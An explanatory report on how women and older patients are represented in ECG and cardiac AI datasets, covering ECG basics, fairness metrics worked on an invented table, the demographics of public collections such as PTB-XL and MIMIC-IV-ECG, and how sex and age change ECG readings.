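# Underrepresentation of women and older patients in cardiac and ECG training data, and its effect on model fairness

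## ECGs, the models that read them, and how fairness is measured

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The test is cheap, quick and painless, and hospitals use it routinely. Since the late 2010s, researchers have trained neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, to find heart disease in ECGs, including disease that a cardiologist cannot see in them. The networks learn mostly from hospital-derived datasets, which are built from tests that doctors ordered in routine care rather than from a sample of the population. Some of these datasets include few women or few very old patients.

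A group is underrepresented when its share of a dataset is smaller than its share of a stated comparison population, such as all adults in a country or everyone with the disease. A model trained on few women, or few people over 80, may make more mistakes when doctors use it on patients from those groups. Most of the datasets record sex as a single field, female or male, and studies usually classify patients as women or men by that field alone.

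### What an ECG records

For a standard ECG, a technician attaches ten electrodes, one to each limb and six across the chest. The machine uses the voltages between them to draw twelve traces, called leads, which show the same heartbeats from different angles, usually for ten seconds. Every normal beat has the same sequence of shapes. The P wave, a small bump, appears as the electrical signal spreads through the upper chambers of the heart. The QRS complex, a tall, narrow spike, follows as the signal crosses the ventricles, the lower chambers that pump blood to the lungs and body. The T wave comes last, as the ventricles reset.

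A cardiologist first checks the rate and rhythm, then the widths, heights and levels of parts of the trace. Irregularly spaced spikes with no P waves before them point to atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder. A QRS complex longer than 0.12 seconds suggests a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, a very tall one may mean thickened heart muscle, and a raised or lowered stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave can be a sign of a heart attack. Normal ranges come from population studies and vary somewhat with sex and age.

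An ECG records the heart's electrical activity. To see the heart move, doctors order an echocardiogram, an ultrasound film that shows the valves and yields the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. A low ejection fraction indicates a weak heart. Mechanical problems also leave traces in the ECG, though these can be faint. The review *Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease* explains that a narrowed or leaking valve puts the heart under chronic strain, which changes the size of its chambers and the path of the electrical signal. Ozek, Mohan and colleagues note in *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) that a low ejection fraction has no single characteristic waveform; its signs are subtle, spread over several leads and mixed up with those of other illnesses. Cardiologists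 have therefore not used the ECG to screen for it.

### How a network learns from ECGs

A computer stores an ECG as a grid of numbers. A ten-second recording from twelve leads, sampled 500 times a second, contains 60,000 of them. A neural network multiplies and adds these numbers in layers, using adjustable weights, to produce a score between 0 and 1. Before training, the weights are random, so the score is meaningless.

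Training requires a label for each ECG, 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. A formula called the loss turns the distance between the model's score and the label into a penalty. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. For a patient who has the disease, a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.30. The training program works out which small change to each weight would lower the average penalty over a batch of records, makes the change, and moves on to the next batch. Because the penalty is averaged over records, a group that supplies one record in twenty has little influence on the final weights.

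Ozek and colleagues, half of them at the company Walkky, used data from 17,529 patients at ten sites in three US health systems. Each patient had an ECG and then, within 30 days, an echocardiogram. The team labeled patients 1 if their ejection fraction was 40% or less. They trained the model on 10,142 patients, tuned it on 3,295, and tested it on 4,092 from three sites whose data were not used to develop it.

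Labels can also come from sources other than echocardiograms. For rhythm disorders, developers often use a cardiologist's reading of the same ECG. This works because the disorder is visible in the trace, but the model also learns to reproduce the cardiologist's mistakes. Diagnosis codes from hospital records are cheaper and far more plentiful. The studies reviewed in *Artificial intelligence bias in the prediction and detection of cardiovascular disease* (Mihan, Pandey and Van Spall, 2024) took their labels from echocardiograms, health records, X-ray images of the coronary arteries and, in one case, the ECG machine's software.

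The choice of label matters for fairness because a diagnosis code records whether someone diagnosed the disease, which can differ from whether the patient has it. Mihan and colleagues point out that women and ethnic minority patients are more likely to have a missed or late diagnosis of heart disease. A woman with undiagnosed heart failure is labeled healthy in the training data. If the test data come from the same records, a model that misses such cases is scored as correct. Echocardiogram labels avoid much of this problem, but they exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the scan, and access, cost and referral habits influence who gets one.

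### What the models are for

Most of the models relevant to this report help doctors decide who should have an echocardiogram. Bartusik-Aebisher, Rogóż and Aebisher (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and ECG*, describe EAGLE, a randomized trial of this use in 22,641 primary care patients. Doctors with access to a model's reading diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% for doctors without it.

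EchoNext, a current example, flags adults who may have structural heart disease, meaning trouble with the valves, walls or chambers. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared it for sale in June 2026. NewYork-Presbyterian (2026), the hospital system whose researchers helped develop it, says it was trained on more than 700,000 pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, an outside test of a smaller version, gives a figure of more than one million for the original model. In the FDA's clearance summary (2026), the manufacturer, Pathwai, reports a test on 102,219 patients in the United States and Canada. EchoNext detected 73.7% of those with structural disease and correctly ruled it out in 75.2% of those without it. Pathwai adds that results by age and sex met its acceptance criteria. The summary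 includes neither the criteria nor the results by group, so outsiders cannot tell how large a gap between women and men would have been acceptable.

### The measures, on one invented table

Suppose a hospital tests a model for low ejection fraction on 1,000 men and 1,000 women. 200 of the men and 100 of the women have the condition, so its prevalence (the share of a group that has it) is 20% in men and 10% in women. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the model gives only three different scores.

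| Model's score | Men with disease | Men without | Women with disease | Women without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 120 | 40 | 60 | 45 |
| 0.25 | 40 | 120 | 20 | 135 |
| 0.06 | 40 | 640 | 20 | 720 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 100 | 900 |

The decision threshold is the score above which the output counts as positive. At a threshold of 0.20, everyone in the top two rows goes for an echocardiogram.

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the model correctly flags. It is (120 + 40) / 200 = 80% for men and (60 + 20) / 100 = 80% for women. The false negative rate, the share of diseased patients the model misses, is therefore 20% for both. Specificity is the share of disease-free patients the model correctly identifies as disease-free. It is 640 / 800 = 80% for men and 720 / 900 = 80% for women. The false positive rate, the share of disease-free patients the model wrongly flags, is therefore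 also 20% for both.

If the threshold is raised to 0.50, only the top row is positive, and sensitivity drops to 60% while specificity rises to 95% for both sexes. The model is the same at both thresholds, so its sensitivity means little without the matching specificity. Choosing a threshold means judging how harmful each kind of error is. Among ten patients with a 10% risk, one is ill and nine are not. Ozek and colleagues observe that a doctor who refers all ten is treating one missed diagnosis as at least nine times as bad as one unnecessary scan. A threshold of 20% implies that a missed diagnosis is four times as bad as an unnecessary scan.

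Overall accuracy, the share of all patients the model classifies correctly, is a poor measure when disease is rare. A model that labeled every woman in the table disease-free would be 90% accurate but miss every case. Accuracy is also easy to confuse with sensitivity. In comparing EchoNext with 13 cardiologists on 3,200 ECGs, NewYork-Presbyterian describes EchoNext's 77% as the share of heart problems found but the cardiologists' 64% as accuracy.

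The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does away with the threshold. Pick one diseased and one disease-free patient at random: the AUROC is the chance that the diseased one has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Of the diseased men, 60% score 0.75, which beats 95% of the disease-free men and ties with 5%, for a chance of 0.975. Another 20% score 0.25, which beats 80% and ties with 15%, for 0.875. The last 20% score 0.06 and can only tie, with 80%, for 0.40. So the AUROC is

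0.6 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.84.

The percentages for women are identical, and so is their AUROC.

A model's AUROC can stay almost the same while its sensitivity and specificity change substantially. Ozek and colleagues gave diseased patients extra weight during training. When they removed that weight, the AUROC fell only from 0.878 to 0.874, but sensitivity fell from 81.2% to 73.7% and specificity rose from 81.0% to 85.7%.

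Calibration is the agreement between predicted risk and the observed frequency of disease. Among men who score 0.75, 120 of 160 (75%) have the disease. The frequency is 40 of 160 (25%) in the next row and 40 of 680 (6%) in the last row, so men's scores can be read as risks. The model overstates women's risk in every row, as the observed frequencies are 60 of 105 (57%), 20 of 155 (13%) and 20 of 740 (3%).

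Bad calibration is often easy to fix. In Ozek and colleagues' test, the raw scores averaged 28.4%, though only 8.7% of patients had the disease, because of the extra weight and the copying of diseased patients' records during training. A simple correction, fitted on the tuning patients, lowered the average to 8.6% without changing the AUROC, sensitivity or specificity.

### Three meanings of "fair"

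The invented model is fair to women by two measures but not by a third. Its AUROC is 0.84 for both sexes, and its error rates at a single threshold are also equal, since it misses 20% of patients with disease and wrongly flags 20% of healthy patients in each group. However, its calibration differs between women and men.

The obvious repair is to replace the women's scores with their true frequencies, 0.57, 0.13 and 0.03, so that a score means the same risk for women and men. This does not change the women's ranking, so their AUROC is still 0.84. But the women in the middle row drop from 0.25 to 0.13, below the threshold of 0.20, and no longer get a scan. Specificity for women is now 95% and sensitivity is 60%, so the model misses 40% of the diseased women, compared with 20% of the diseased men.

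Both versions are defensible. Using calibrated scores with one threshold means that a man and a woman at the same risk get the same treatment, while equal error rates give a sick woman the same chance of being found as a sick man. The hospital could have both calibrated scores and equal error rates by giving women a lower threshold, say 0.10, but it would then scan women at 13% risk and turn away men at the same risk. More data would not settle which version to use, because the disagreement is about what patients are owed.

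The trouble comes from prevalence. The chance that a positive result is correct, called the positive predictive value, is

(sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)).

With the original scores and 80% for both sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value is 50% for men and 31% for women. When two groups have the same error rates but different prevalence, their predictive values must differ unless the model produces no false positives. Calibration, however, can coexist with equal error rates at a particular threshold when there are many score levels, though this isn't guaranteed.

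Real models show the same pattern. In Ozek and colleagues' test, 11.3% of the men and 6.1% of the women had a low ejection fraction. Sensitivity was almost the same for men and women, at 81.4% and 81.0%, and so was the AUROC, at 0.873 and 0.879. Using the formula, these figures mean a positive result is right for about 33% of men and 23% of women. Pathwai made a similar calculation for leaking valves, one of the conditions EchoNext flags. The predictive value is 42.2% where 16.4% of patients have the condition, and would be 16.0% where 5% do.

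Prevalence does not explain every gap. Ozek and colleagues found a low ejection fraction in similar shares of patients under 60 (8.2%) and over 75 (9.3%), but specificity was 89.3% in the younger group and 72.3% in the older one. A different threshold for older patients could recover some of that specificity, since their sensitivity was higher (86.6% against 80.0%). It would not change the AUROC, which was 0.918 under 60 and 0.850 over 75, meaning the model was worse at distinguishing patients with a low ejection fraction from those without one in the older group.

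### The chain of claims

The argument that underrepresentation makes heart models unfair, and that better-balanced data would fix them, needs four things to be true:

1. Women and older patients are scarce in the training data.
2. Their scarcity causes models to perform worse for them.
3. Studies can measure the gap in performance.
4. Rebalancing the data closes the gap.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. Patients over 75 were not scarce in Ozek and colleagues' test, where they made up 31% of the total, and the tuning patients, who came from the same sites as the training patients, had a mean age of 66.5. Specificity was still far lower for the over-75s than for younger patients. Ozek and colleagues attribute this to changes in the ageing heart's ECG that resemble those of a weak heart. That is plausible, but they did not test it by training on more or fewer older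 patients. The near-equal results for women and men, in data that were about half female, fit the second claim but do not prove it, because the study did not test the effect of training on more or fewer women either.

Performance measured on a small subgroup can be misleading. The model caught 100% of the Asian patients with a low ejection fraction, but there were only seven of them, and Ozek and colleagues rightly flag the figure for caution. A subgroup of women over 80 can easily be as small.

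Mihan and colleagues describe a study of 109,490 outpatients that tested rebalancing. Its models predicted heart disease and stroke from health records, not ECGs, and were more likely to underestimate risk in women than in men. Resampling the records by group size made no significant difference. Resampling by the proportion of cases in each group narrowed the gap between women and men but made the models less accurate.

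## Who is in the public heart datasets and who is missing

Women and older patients are scarce in some heart datasets but not in others. Women make up 28% of the patients in one public ECG collection and supply about 60% of the recordings in another. Hospital archives usually contain many people in their sixties and seventies but few over 89, and older people with healthy hearts are hard to find in any dataset.

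### Seven ECG collections

The smallest collection in the table below is the PTB Diagnostic ECG Database, from the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), Germany's national institute for measurement. *Clustering Analysis of Aging Diseases and Chronic Habits* (Tseng, Li and colleagues, 2020) counts 209 men and 81 women in it. Of the 268 people with a clinical summary, 148 had had a heart attack and 52 were healthy controls. PTB-XL comes from the same institute but shares no recordings with the smaller set. About 44% of the ECGs in PTB-XL are normal, according to *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2022).

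CODE-15 comes from a telehealth network that reads ECGs for local clinics in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. Its documentation, *CODE-15%*, describes it as a sample of 15% of the patients in a larger archive called CODE. The sex and age figures in the table are for all of CODE and come from *Automated multilabel diagnosis on electrocardiographic images and signals*. MIMIC-IV-ECG comes from a single hospital in Boston. Its documentation, *MIMIC-IV-ECG* (2023), gives its size, and *Age Prediction From 12-lead Electrocardiograms Using Deep Learning* (Barros, German-Mesner and colleagues, 2024) gives its make-up.

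*Electrocardiographic sex index* (Karabayir, Celik and colleagues, 2025) describes two more datasets, a public collection from hospitals in Shaoxing and Ningbo, China, and the private archive of Wake Forest University's medical school in North Carolina. The last row is *The Danish Nationwide Electrocardiogram (ECG) Cohort* (Polcwiartek, Andersen and colleagues, 2024), which contains digital ECGs from Denmark's public hospitals and ambulances between 2000 and 2021. Outsiders can access these data only through a Danish research institution. The Danish and Wake Forest archives are still useful for comparison because nobody selected their patients by diagnosis.

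| Collection | Size | Women | Age in years | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTB Diagnostic | 549 ECGs, 290 patients | 28% | 17–87, mean 57 | Tseng and colleagues |
| PTB-XL | 21,799 ECGs, 18,869 patients | 48% | 0–95, median 62 | Wagner and colleagues |
| CODE-15 | 345,779 ECGs, 233,770 patients | about 60% of ECGs (parent archive) | median 54, middle half 41–67 (parent archive) | *CODE-15%*; *Automated multilabel diagnosis* |
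| Shaoxing-Ningbo | 45,152 ECGs | 43.6% | mean 59, SD 19.5 | Karabayir and colleagues |
| MIMIC-IV-ECG | about 800,000 ECGs, nearly 160,000 patients | 49% of ECGs | median 66 | *MIMIC-IV-ECG*; Barros and colleagues |
| Wake Forest | 3,573,844 ECGs, 754,761 patients | 51% | mean 61, SD 17 | Karabayir and colleagues |
| Danish cohort | 11,952,430 ECGs, 2,485,987 patients | 52% | median 57, middle half 40–71, at first ECG | Polcwiartek and colleagues |

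SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely ages spread around the mean. The Shaoxing-Ningbo row has no patient count because the published one looks wrong. Karabayir and colleagues give 10,646 patients, which is the number of recordings in an earlier release from Shaoxing alone. *A Multimodal, Electrocardiography-Centric Clinical Data Platform With Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Querying* (Rodrigo Rivero, Gallego Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) merges that earlier release with eight other sources.

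Some rows count patients and others count ECGs. Patients in MIMIC-IV-ECG and in the Danish cohort have about five ECGs each on average, and those who come back often are usually sicker and older, so they make up a larger share of recordings than of patients. Half the Danish patients were under 57 at their first ECG, yet 45% of all the ECGs come from people aged 61 to 80. A model trained on every recording is therefore trained on an older mix than one trained on a single ECG per patient.

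### A reversed sex code in PTB-XL

PTB-XL is often used in fairness research, partly because it is nearly balanced by sex, but sources disagree about which sex is the majority. Naeem (2026), in *Demographic-aware temporal graph attention for fair and accurate cardiac abnormality detection*, describes it as 47.5% male and 52.5% female, while the dataset's creators report 52% male and 48% female.

PTB-XL almost certainly contains more recordings from men than from women, as its makers report. Their original paper, *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2020), defines the sex column as 0 for male and 1 for female, so the column's average is the share of women. Naeem reports an average of 0.475 for the training data and correctly calls it the proportion female, but the paper's description of the dataset attaches the same figure to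 men. *Estimating critical values from electrocardiogram using a deep ordinal convolutional neural network*, which also used PTB-XL, counts 11,379 recordings from men and 10,458 from women, in line with the makers' account.

The mistake is easy to make because CODE-15 codes sex the opposite way, in a column named "is_male", and anyone who works with both datasets has to switch between the two codes. The error may be confined to one sentence of Naeem's paper. If it is also in the program that splits the test results by sex, a model that was worse for women would appear to be worse for men by the same amount.

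### Whole archives and hand-picked collections

The share of women in the table roughly follows how patients were selected. Women make up 49% to 52% of the MIMIC-IV-ECG, Wake Forest and Denmark archives, which included everyone who had an ECG. They make up 28% of PTB Diagnostic, the one collection built around a diagnosis.

A larger survey, *Demographic reporting in biosignal datasets* (Jiang, Ashar and colleagues, 2024), also found more men than women. It examined the datasets on PhysioNet, a public repository of heart, brain, muscle and other body signals. ECG datasets had on average 24% more men than women. If that is a gap in percentage points, the average split is 62 to 38. This average gives a dataset of 50 people the same weight as one of 50,000. When the survey counted participants instead, across all kinds of signal and excluding pregnancy studies, 51.6% were male and 41.3% female,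 with the rest unrecorded. The smaller gap is consistent with small, hand-picked datasets leaning male and large archives not doing so. The evidence is weak, though, because the second figure includes signals unrelated to the heart and the differences between kinds of signal were not statistically significant.

There are exceptions in both directions. The Brazilian archives include patients regardless of diagnosis and have clearly more women than men. *CODE-II*, a newer archive from the same telehealth network, has 2,093,807 patients, 59.1% of them women. Data from the US Veterans Health Administration also come from routine care, but *A scoping review of applications of natural language processing* describes the patients as predominantly older men. The Shaoxing-Ningbo collection, published for research on rhythm disorders, falls between the two.

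Choosing patients by procedure doesn't always produce a male majority either. *Multi-View Echocardiographic Embedding for Accessible AI Development* used 7,169 echocardiogram studies, and 51.5% of the patients with a recorded sex were women. A dataset reflects the sex balance of the people its hospital or clinic serves, and selection by diagnosis shifts that balance toward whichever sex has the diagnosis more often. Many early heart datasets focused on heart attacks and blocked arteries, which doctors diagnose more often in men, especially before old age. In PTB Diagnostic, the women's average age was 61.6 and the men's was 55.5. The two small tables of heart patients in the UCI repository, covered in a later section, are also early datasets of this kind.

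### How patients drop out along the way

Between the general population and a training set there are several points where people can fall out, and they don't all favour men.

Who appears in the datasets depends first on who gets an ECG. In 2021, the patients with an ECG in the Danish cohort amounted to 11% of the country's population. Polcwiartek and colleagues call the cohort "unselected", and they did not choose patients by disease. But a doctor or an ambulance crew chose each patient for an ECG, and the data do not record why, which the team considers an important limitation. The cohort also has no ECGs from general practitioners or private clinics. In CODE-II, by contrast, most ECGs came from primary care and 73.2% were for elective cases. This difference in setting may be why the Brazilian archives have more women, but it is hard to be sure because Brazil and Denmark differ in many other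 ways.

Heart trouble becomes more common with age, so doctors order more ECGs for older people. As a result, people over 60 make up a far larger share of the recordings than of the population.

Datasets that take their labels from echocardiograms leave out patients who never had the scan. The 7,169 echocardiogram studies were just over half female, and the paired ECGs and echocardiograms that Ozek and colleagues used were roughly half female, with 31% of the test patients over 75. These figures don't show a shortage of women, even though doctors miss heart disease more often in women. They don't prove equal access either, because if more women than men needed the scan, an even split would mean too few women got it. It is also unclear from the totals whether the women who were scanned had the same symptoms as the men.

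Some researchers then remove everyone with heart disease to study normal hearts. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence–Derived Heart Age with Chronological Age*, trained a network to estimate people's age from their ECGs. They started with 2,065,124 ECGs from one Korean hospital and kept 292,484, or 14%. They excluded 723,147 for heart disease, 989,650 because they had no matching patient record or had a duplicate or damaged signal, and about 60,000 because the person's age was missing, under 18 or over 90.

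The remaining group is 57.7% female and has very few older people. The health filter could explain both, since men and older people are more likely to have heart disease and be excluded. The filter also depends on earlier testing. Kim and colleagues removed patients whose X-ray or CT scan showed an artery narrowed by half or more, but this could not catch narrowing in people who had never been scanned.

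Training a model to predict illness or death requires records of what happened to each patient after the ECG. Denmark is unusually good at tracking this because a personal identity number links each ECG to national registers of illness and death. In the United States, patients are harder to follow because they change hospitals and move between states. Karabayir and colleagues, who predicted death within a year, used death records from North Carolina and the states around it, so a patient who died in California could be counted as alive. Selecting patients for each prediction barely changed the share of women, who were 51% of the whole Wake Forest archive, 48% of the group for predicting death and 51% of the group for predicting heart failure. The kidney failure group was limited to people with chronic kidney disease and a blood test within two weeks of the ECG, which left only 1,236 people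 and raised the mean age from 61 to 70.

Women are scarcest in studies that patients have to enrol in. HealthDay's *Women still underrepresented in cardiovascular trials* (2025) reports on a review of 1,079 heart trials with about 1.4 million participants. The median trial had 0.39 women per man (28% women) in coronary heart disease and 0.5 (33%) in arrhythmia. For heart failure, a review in *JAMA Cardiology* found too few older patients as well as too few women, according to Cardiovascular Business. These figures do not show that women are less willing to take part, because enrolment also depends on who qualifies and who is invited. UK Biobank, a large British volunteer study, has heart scans balanced by sex but not by race, according to *Applications and implementation of generative artificial intelligence in cardiovascular imaging*. Trials influence ECG models less than they influence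 drugs, because the models learn mostly from routine hospital records.

### The very old and the healthy old

Public heart datasets have too few of the oldest patients and too few older people without heart disease. The shortage doesn't show in the median age, which is 66 in MIMIC-IV-ECG and 62 in PTB-XL.

In the Korean study, people aged 80 or over supplied 2,590 ECGs, or 1.4% of the roughly 187,000 in the published age groups. The full dataset has 292,484 ECGs, so the share there could differ slightly. The model underestimated the age of people in their eighties by an average of 10.3 years and put 70.3% of them in the 70–79 group. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model may have been more accurate for middle-aged people because they made up most of the data. They also mention changes in the ageing heart, and the possibility that people who reach their eighties free of heart disease are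 unusually healthy. The error also has a statistical cause, because predictions closer to the middle of the age range keep a model's average error down when age can't be predicted precisely. Consistent with this, the model overestimated the age of people in their twenties by 6.2 years. The study can't separate these causes.

Many public datasets do not give an age for the very oldest patients, because US privacy rules treat an exact age above 89 as information that could identify someone. PTB-XL lists everyone aged 90 or over as 300 years old. Rodrigo Rivero and colleagues found 257 such patients, with 293 recordings. That is about 1.4% of the patients, which is more than the over-89s' share of most national populations but still very few people to learn from. Wagner and colleagues recommend dividing the dataset into ten parts and testing on one, which would leave about 29 recordings from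 people over 89 in the test set.

If the 293 recordings with the placeholder age of 300 come from people who are really about 92, treating 300 as a real age raises the average age of the whole dataset by nearly three years. Rodrigo Rivero and colleagues sensibly left these patients out of calculations that use age but kept their ECGs in the database. Naeem's paper reports removing recordings from patients "aged over 95 years" as probable data-entry errors. Because 300 is over 95, that rule removes everyone aged 90 or more. This would explain most of the 330 recordings that Naeem dropped, and a model designed for fairness by age was probably developed without any patients over 89.

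MIMIC-IV-ECG hides ages differently. Its makers move all of a patient's dates into the future by a random amount. For anyone who passes 89 during the years covered, they add a further shift, so that only the time between visits can be recovered. Barros and colleagues, whose models estimated age and sex, therefore set a rule to include only patients who were under 90 at every visit. This rule also excludes ECGs taken before 90 if the patient had a later visit at 90 or older, so a woman's ECGs at 84 and 87 would be left out if she had another at 91.

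The rule may not have taken effect. The training, validation and test sets in the paper add up to 800,035 ECGs, the same number that Rodrigo Rivero and colleagues report for the whole of MIMIC-IV-ECG. Either the paper's counts are from before the exclusions and the models learned nothing about the very old patients, or these patients stayed in with false ages and the models learned the wrong ages for them.

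The Danish cohort avoids the problem because it takes ages from the civil register and keeps the data on secure servers. It is therefore one of the better datasets for studying people in their nineties, but most researchers who use PTB-XL can't access it.

Older people with healthy hearts are scarce in the public datasets because they have less reason to be in a hospital and because researchers who want healthy volunteers tend to recruit the young. Jiang and colleagues could calculate a mean age for 114 PhysioNet datasets. In 43 of them, the mean was between 24 and 36, and most of those covered healthy people or athletes. Another 23 had a mean age between 60 and 70, and about half of those were about illness or hospital care. Only two datasets in the repository covered healthy older people.

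This gap could affect specificity in particular. A network learns what a normal 80-year-old's ECG looks like from 80-year-olds without the disease, but most of those in hospital data are there because of another health problem. A shortage of healthy old people in the training data may partly explain the low specificity of Ozek and colleagues' model in the over-75s, alongside the overlap between ageing and disease that the team proposed.

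### Underrepresented compared with whom?

PTB Diagnostic is 28% female. That is a severe shortage compared with the general population, which is about half female, but it matches the median coronary heart disease trial. The comparison with trials is a poor one because they are skewed too, but it shows how much an assessment of underrepresentation depends on the reference group.

For diseases that are more common in one sex, researchers often use the participation-to-prevalence ratio:

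(share of women in the dataset) / (share of women among people with the disease).

A ratio of 1 means women are present in proportion to their share of patients. By a common convention, anything between 0.8 and 1.2 is acceptable. The same formula works for people over 80 or any other group.

Ozek and colleagues' test data can serve as an example. About half of the 4,092 patients were women, and a low ejection fraction turned up in 6.1% of the women and 11.3% of the men. That makes roughly 125 women and 231 men with the condition, so women were 35% of the diseased patients. POCN's *Representation of Women in Heart Failure Clinical Trials* puts women at nearly 50% of US adults with heart failure. The ratio is

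0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70,

which counts as underrepresentation.

However, the denominator should be the share of women among people with a low ejection fraction, not among everyone with heart failure. Many people with heart failure have a normal ejection fraction, and Karabayir and colleagues note that women are more likely to have that form, while men are more prone to the form with a low one. If women are also 35% of people with a low ejection fraction, the ratio for the same patients is 1.0.

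Even a correct ratio of 1.0 leaves the model with only about half as many diseased women as diseased men to learn from, because the ratio measures proportions, not numbers. The ratio is also based on diagnosed patients, so missed diagnoses in women make a dataset look fairer than it is. Suppose women are 50% of the people with a disease but only 40% of those diagnosed. A dataset whose patients are 36% female would score 0.90 against the diagnosed patients but 0.72 against everyone with the disease.

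For a medical product, the most important comparison is between the dataset and the patients the product will be used on. A model that reads every ECG in a hospital should be trained on people like that hospital's patients, while a model that general practitioners use to screen healthy people over 65 needs many such people in its training data. The Danish cohort would suit the hospital model well. But it contains no ECGs from general practice, which is a serious gap for the screening model regardless of the cohort's size or sex balance.

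Whether an age group is underrepresented also depends on the comparison population. Nearly every hospital archive overrepresents people in their sixties and seventies relative to the resident population, but the same archive might underrepresent them relative to people with heart failure, who are mostly old.

### What the documentation leaves out

These comparisons require demographic data on the people in each dataset. Jiang and colleagues checked all 181 datasets on PhysioNet as of July 2023. Of the 175 with human subjects, only 12 (6.9%) reported all four of age, sex or gender, race, and ethnicity, and 25 reported none of them.

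The combined figure of 6.9% makes the reporting of sex and age look worse than it is. Sex or gender was available for 142 datasets (81%) and age for 139 (79%). The combined figure is lower because race was available for only 13% and ethnicity for 8%. Still, about one dataset in five cannot be checked for its balance of women and men. The omissions also spread, because researchers often build small datasets from larger ones, and a smaller dataset can only include what was recorded in the larger one.

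Heart failure datasets have similar gaps. Of 72 that researchers used to develop AI tools for the disease in articles from 2012 to 2022, 62 reported age and 61 reported sex or gender. Only 21 reported race or ethnicity, and 89% of the people in those 21 were white. Eight reported anything about income or social position. Only 20 of the 72 were fully open, so outsiders cannot calculate missing figures from the data for most of them.

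The MIMIC-IV-ECG files don't include the patient's sex, which is stored in a separate hospital database. Barros and colleagues linked the two and found that women supplied 49% of the recordings. Rodrigo Rivero and colleagues merged the ECG files into their platform without linking them to that database, and 37% of all patients on the platform have no recorded sex, nearly all of them from MIMIC. Comparisons of women and men on that platform therefore rely in practice on the other sources, whose recordings come mostly from Brazil.

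Separate totals for sex and age are not enough to identify the patients most likely to be missing. A dataset can be half female and a tenth over 80 and still have hardly any women over 80 without heart disease. Counting these women requires the sex, a usable age and the diagnosis of each person. Jiang and colleagues recommend that datasets provide such details for every participant, with everyone over 89 reported as a single group to protect their privacy. PTB-XL already comes close to this, but users need to know that it records ages of 90 or over as 300.

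## How a shortage of patients can become a model's errors

A shortage of women or older patients can harm a model only if their ECGs differ from other people's in ways that matter for the diagnosis. If a weak heart produced the same trace in a woman of 85 as in a man of 50, a network could learn all it needed from men's records. The ECGs do differ, and researchers have measured by how much. These differences can cause errors in several ways, and more data does not fix all of them.

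### How sex and age show in the tracing

One of the largest sets of normal values comes from the Brazilian telehealth network behind CODE-15. For *Normal limits of the electrocardiogram derived from a large database*, Palhares, Marcolino and colleagues (2017) started with about 1.5 million ECGs. They removed repeat recordings, tracings with clear abnormalities, and people who took medication or reported conditions such as high blood pressure. That left 486,014 people, including 9,118 in their eighties. The table gives the median for each group.

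| Measurement | Men 20–29 | Women 20–29 | Men 80–89 | Women 80–89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 65 | 73 | 68 | 73 |
| PR interval (ms) | 148 | 142 | 164 | 156 |
| QRS duration (ms) | 96 | 88 | 94 | 88 |
| QTc, Bazett's formula (ms) | 406 | 426 | 431 | 441 |

The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex and measures the delay as the signal passes from the upper chambers to the lower ones. The QT interval runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave. It shortens when the heart beats faster, so doctors correct it for heart rate and call the result QTc.

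Women have a longer QTc than men, by 20 ms in their twenties and 10 ms in their eighties. Some of that gap comes from the formula used to correct for heart rate, since Fridericia's, another common formula, gives gaps of 11 and 6 ms for the same recordings. *Sex and Age Differences in Electrocardiographic Parameters Among Adults With Normal ECGs*, a much smaller study of 313 normal ECGs from Nigeria, found a gap of 12 to 15 ms.

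Conduction slows with age, and the upper end of the normal range moves further than the median. In the Brazilian data, 2% of men in their twenties have a PR interval above 200 ms, and 2% of men in their eighties have one above 246 ms. A reading of 230 ms would therefore be unusual in a healthy man of 25 but unremarkable in one of 85, although doctors often use a single limit of 220 ms. The Nigerian study found no change in the PR interval with age, but none of its recordings exceeded 200 ms, probably because the cardiologist had already excluded longer ones as abnormal. *Combined Effects of Age and Comorbidities on Electrocardiographic Parameters*, which covered 130,471 patients not selected for good health, found that both the PR interval and QTc changed steadily with age.

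ECG voltages are lower in women. In *Deep neural networks reveal novel sex-specific electrocardiographic features relevant for mortality risk*, Siegersma, van de Leur and colleagues (2022) report a median Cornell voltage of 1.41 mV for men and 1.15 mV for women. Doctors use this measure, the sum of wave heights from two leads, to look for thickened heart muscle. The medians exclude people whose sex the team's network misclassified, which slightly exaggerates the gap.

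The ST segment, the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave, sits higher in healthy men, especially young ones. In *Sex‐Specific Prevalence and Distribution of Electrocardiographic Variants in Healthy Vietnamese Freshmen*, 6.1% of male students but only 0.1% of female students had early repolarization, a usually harmless pattern that can resemble a heart attack. Guidelines allow for this difference. According to Vitali, Azzolini and colleagues (2026) in *Sex differences in electrocardiographic patterns among patients with acute coronary syndromes*, European doctors look for a rise in two of the chest leads of at least 2.5 mm in men under 40 and 2 mm in older men, with a lower cut-off for women.

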